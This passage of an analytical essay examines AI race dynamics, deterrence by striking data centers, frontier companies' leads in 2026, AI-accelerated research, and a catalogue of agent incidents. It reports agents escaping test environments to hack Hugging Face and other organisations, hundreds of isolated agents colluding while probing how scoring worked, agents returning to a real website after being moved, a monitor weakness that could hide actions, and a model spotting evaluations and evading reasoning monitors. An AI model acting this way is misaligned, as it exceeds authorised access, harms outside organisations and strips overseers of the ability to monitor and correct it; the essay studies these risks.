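Critics often argue that deterrence needs a clear line, and AI has none. The leader could make each training run slightly larger than the last, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that a vague line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but it would probably go further if it knew NATO would never do so. An attacker could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show what it will not tolerate.

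Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objection is harder to answer. Bombing large data centers does not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips. In time, a developer could make the same advances without a large data center, so this kind of deterrence can only be temporary. They also worry that AI could make projects so resistant to hacking that only missiles could stop them. A state might then fire at a data center because it wrongly suspected a secret project inside. Countries in such a standoff might also train their AI systems to outmaneuver powerful enemies, which could make the systems more likely to seek power for themselves.

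Deterrence also works better if projects are easy to attack. Delaney suggests supporters of deterrence might want companies to build data centers in remote places, where strikes would kill fewer people, and to use less than the highest level of cybersecurity. But weaker security also makes theft easier.

A successful attack could remove one developer and leave its rivals intact, as culling requires. But the attacker would target whichever developer was ahead, and that developer might be more careful than the one in second place.

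### What resistance does to the two clocks

Resistance delays victory, so the reckless leader has more time to have an accident. The extra time adds only state hazard, though, and an attack that shuts down the leader's data centers might reduce that hazard for a while, because the dangerous AI would no longer be running there.

Resistance also raises the risk of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence even if nobody attacks a data center. A state that fears its missiles could be destroyed may put them on higher alert and react to weaker warnings. Aschenbrenner expects a strong temptation to strike rival data centers in the short period before one side gains a permanent lead.

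Closer rivals also push the leader to hurry. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would let the United States spend six months on safety during an intelligence explosion, while a two-month lead would leave no room for delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developing AI twice as fast halves the time researchers have to use each generation of AI for safety work.

The competing-risks formula can include all three effects. If ω is the hazard rate of a war that ends the race, the chance that victory comes first is μ/(λ + μ + ω). The table starts from the earlier example, with a 5 percent annual hazard of self-inflicted catastrophe and an expected 18 months to victory. The changes from that example are illustrative.

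| Situation | Victory first | Self-inflicted catastrophe first | War first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Rivals double the expected time to victory | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| They also create a 5 percent annual hazard of war | 77% | 12% | 12% |
| The leader then doubles its own hazard to cut the expected time to two years | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Doubling the time to victory almost doubles the chance that the leader fails first, but the leader still wins seven times in eight. When the danger of war is added, war prevents more of the leader's victories than accidents do. Hurrying doesn't change the leader's chance of winning, but it shortens the race from an average of 2.3 years to 1.5. In this example, a leader that cares only about winning would therefore lose nothing by cutting safety work, and it would gain if hurrying also gave its rivals less time to organise an attack.

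## The frontier AI companies in 2026

The rates in that example are invented, but there are some real measurements of how far ahead each of the leading AI companies is and how often their AI systems have acted without authorisation.

### Leads of weeks and months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the leading model had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median lead had lasted about seven weeks. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for just over three months.

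Companies stay in first place longer than models do, because the model that takes the lead sometimes comes from the company that already held it. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the lead has passed from one company to another 12 times, or roughly once every three months.

The gap between countries is larger. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Decoder reported that CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind and said the gap was widening. DeepSeek estimated 3 to 6 months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but its model did worse in CAISI's private tests than in the company's technical report.

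Chinese models probably trail American ones by about seven months, though the gap varies a lot. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American ones in mathematics but was much further behind in abstract reasoning. A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, prompted new estimates in the summer. The blogger scaling01 warned in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a trend line fitted to past models could miss a sudden jump by the latest one.

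Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity gap may matter more than the general one if, as Aschenbrenner suggests, a leader could disarm its rivals by hacking.

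The next table shows how much faster progress would have to be than in the Industrial Revolution for each gap to meet Kokotajlo's 30-year standard for a decisive lead.

| Gap | Length | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay at the top of Epoch's index | 7 weeks | 220 times |
| Open-weight behind closed models, average in 2026 | 4 months | 90 times |
| Chinese behind American models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 51 times |
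| Chinese behind American models, largest gap since 2023 | 14 months | 26 times |

The American lead over China might be decisive in the upper half of Kokotajlo's range of 10 to 100 times, but a seven-week lead over another company would not be, even at 100 times.

### What released models hide

Epoch's index covers mainly models the public can use, and companies have better ones internally. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three recent internal models. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October.

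The second of these is the basis of Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, 2026, so the public got the model six weeks to three months after its training ended, which is about as long as a typical model stays at the top of the index. By the time of the release, Anthropic had already trained its next model.

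If every company waits equally long before releasing a model, the index shows the right gap, but late. If the front-runner waits longer than its rivals, perhaps because its safety tests take longer or because it wants to keep the model to itself, the index understates its lead. A company that is seven weeks ahead but holds its model back for eight weeks, while its rival releases at once, would appear to be a week behind.

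A company can also use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a short lead might matter more once AI does much of the research. Suppose a model doubles the speed of its developer's research, and the follower is seven months away from building an equivalent. In those seven months the leader makes progress that would have taken 14 months at the old pace. After that, both work at double speed. The leader is still seven months ahead on the calendar, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two cars, but the gap in capability has doubled. If the model made research ten times as fast, the gap would grow to almost six years of progress at the old pace.

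### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, so without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

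Readers can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company used this right on most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The companies' own measures point the same way but are harder to interpret. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and its reliance on questions that people find hard to answer accurately. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the rating draws on tests such as finding out why OpenAI's experiments had failed and cutting the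 time needed to train a small language model.

Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 does not cross the company's threshold for accelerating research. thezvi thinks this is impossible to reconcile with METR's estimate. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, also thinks the report and Anthropic's policy show that the company has crossed the threshold. thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors).

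A doubled pace does not by itself show that AI research has become the self-sustaining loop that Good described, in which the pace would keep rising. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of this question in a July note for METR. Several findings suggest that such a loop had not begun by the autumn of 2026:

- People still direct the research, and most of the speed-up comes from their use of AI as an assistant.
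- Progress only doubled, although staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. Either the reports are inflated or something other than staff time, such as computing power for experiments, limits the pace. The comparison is loose, since the twelvefold figure describes the newest model and the doubling covers a whole year.
- When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate its recent gains.
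- METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Epoch's rankings also cast doubt on how much of an advantage Anthropic has gained. They put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had previously been behind, according to thezvi. If Anthropic had made two years of progress while OpenAI made one, it should now be well ahead, unless it started about a year behind. More likely, OpenAI sped up too, or part of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

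However, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, and it saw some signs that AI systems will soon contribute more on their own. The result also surprised well-informed people such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. During the tests, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets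 that seemed connected to such tests.

METR's own investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Neither account suggests that they were trying to gain power over anyone, but OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

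Other companies had similar incidents. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described further unauthorised actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during security evaluations. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta reached outside systems. In a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

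In an October case, the research firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 of the agents probed Epoch AI's website for confidential material, and some returned to the real site after the researchers had moved them to a copy. The agents reportedly ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although Epoch could not confirm the model and Google did not run the experiment.

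### What the incidents cost

The main consequence of OpenAI's incidents for the company was delay. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the new security requirements caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

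On September 20 a research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences and fixed the weaknesses they found. A few days before training resumed, news came out that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

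The two pauses total 25 days, about half the time a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index but less than 5 percent of an 18-month race. A company can easily lose first place through a two-month delay, but an American company would fall behind its Chinese rivals only if the delay were several times longer.

The official response has been slower. In August, 15 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. On November 16, California sued, alleging that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times, of which it had made 27 public. No court has tested these claims. The state is seeking an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000,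 but it might count them differently. The injunction could matter much more, because it could force OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models.

Investors have not abandoned OpenAI. Bloomberg reports that it is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off its stock market listing until next year. The incidents may have lowered that valuation, since Reuters had reported in September that OpenAI was seeking $1.4 trillion. But it was worth $852 billion in March, before the incidents.

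It is hard to judge whether the consequences fell on the least careful company. OpenAI has the longest public list of incidents. California also alleges that the training run of September 20 continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems had detected the problem. METR and the research group Redwood Research found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

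However, OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, and a company that looks harder will find more of them. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major developer faces these risks and the state has singled out OpenAI. A developer that had the same accidents but never looked for them would have avoided most of the consequences OpenAI has faced.

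The pauses also did not clearly help more careful rivals. While OpenAI slowed down in August, Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic caught up on Epoch's index in November, but it had also had break-ins of its own, and first place was already changing every few weeks before any of the pauses. No company has dropped out of the race. OpenAI's incidents seem to have made it somewhat more careful.

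### No catastrophe in 15 developer-years

None of these incidents ended a company's ability to compete. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI each went the three years from 2024 to 2026 without a self-inflicted catastrophe, for a total of 15 developer-years.

If each company had the same constant hazard rate λ, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time would be e^(−15λ). This falls to 5 percent when

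λ = −ln(0.05)/15 ≈ 0.20

So at 95 percent confidence, the record is compatible with any hazard rate from zero to about 20 percent a year. Lowering the upper bound to 5 percent would take 60 developer-years, and lowering it to 1 percent would take 300, which is 60 years for five companies.

The record is also only weak evidence for choosing among the rates in between. The chance of 15 clean developer-years is 86 percent if the hazard is 1 percent a year and 47 percent if it is 5 percent. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a 65 percent probability.

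Even at the upper-bound risk of 20 percent a year, a reckless developer would have a 74 percent chance of getting through an 18-month race without a self-inflicted catastrophe, so accidents can't be relied on to stop it.

But the bound generously assumes that the companies' accidents are independent. If the companies share so many methods that they would all fail together, there are only three years of evidence, and the upper bound rises to about 1.0 a year. The bound also assumes, again generously, that the hazard has been constant. The models of 2024 could do far less than those of 2026, so their good record is weak evidence about current ones. If only the last year counts, there are five developer-years of evidence, and the upper bound is 0.60 a year.

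For the same reason, the record cannot refute the AI Futures Project's forecast of a 75 percent risk. The forecast covers only the takeoff, and the 15 developer-years in the record came before it. Spread over three companies, the forecast implies a hazard of about 0.31 a year for each. If that rate had applied to those 15 developer-years, the chance of no catastrophe would have been only 1 percent.

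### Why incidents do not give a catastrophe rate

The incidents are much more common than catastrophes, but they don't give a better estimate because nobody knows the chance that an incident turns into a catastrophe. That chance would have to be multiplied by the number of incidents per year, and even this number depends on the definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, while Cross's count of agents reaching outside organisations is five.

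The table applies the same 95 percent bound to the chance of catastrophe per incident, using 20,000 for "tens of thousands".

| What counts as an incident | Number | Highest chance of catastrophe per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching outside systems, in Cross's count | 5 | 45% |
| OpenAI's losses of control, as California alleges | 80 | 3.7% |
| Security incidents under investigation, in Mills's report | 20,000 | 0.015% |

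A broader definition lowers the apparent risk per incident but raises the number of incidents in the same proportion. If the incidents in each row cover the same developer-years, multiplying the two gives the same bound as the absence of catastrophes alone. The incident data would improve on that bound only with independent evidence of how often small incidents grow into large ones.

Incidents also don't occur independently or at a constant rate. A single flaw can let hundreds of agents out at once, as in July, and fixing it prevents a whole class of later incidents. Many of the agents were taking hacking tests, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have. Those conditions could make the incident rate much higher than in ordinary use, and might also make the incidents a poor guide to what the same models would do with broader goals and more access.

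The most serious problem is that a catastrophe might not begin with anything like these incidents. The agents in July left thousands of traces, but a misaligned AI waiting until it could win would try to leave none. A fall in the number of incidents could therefore mean either that AIs were safer or that they were hiding better. OpenAI's own tests give some reason to worry about this. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
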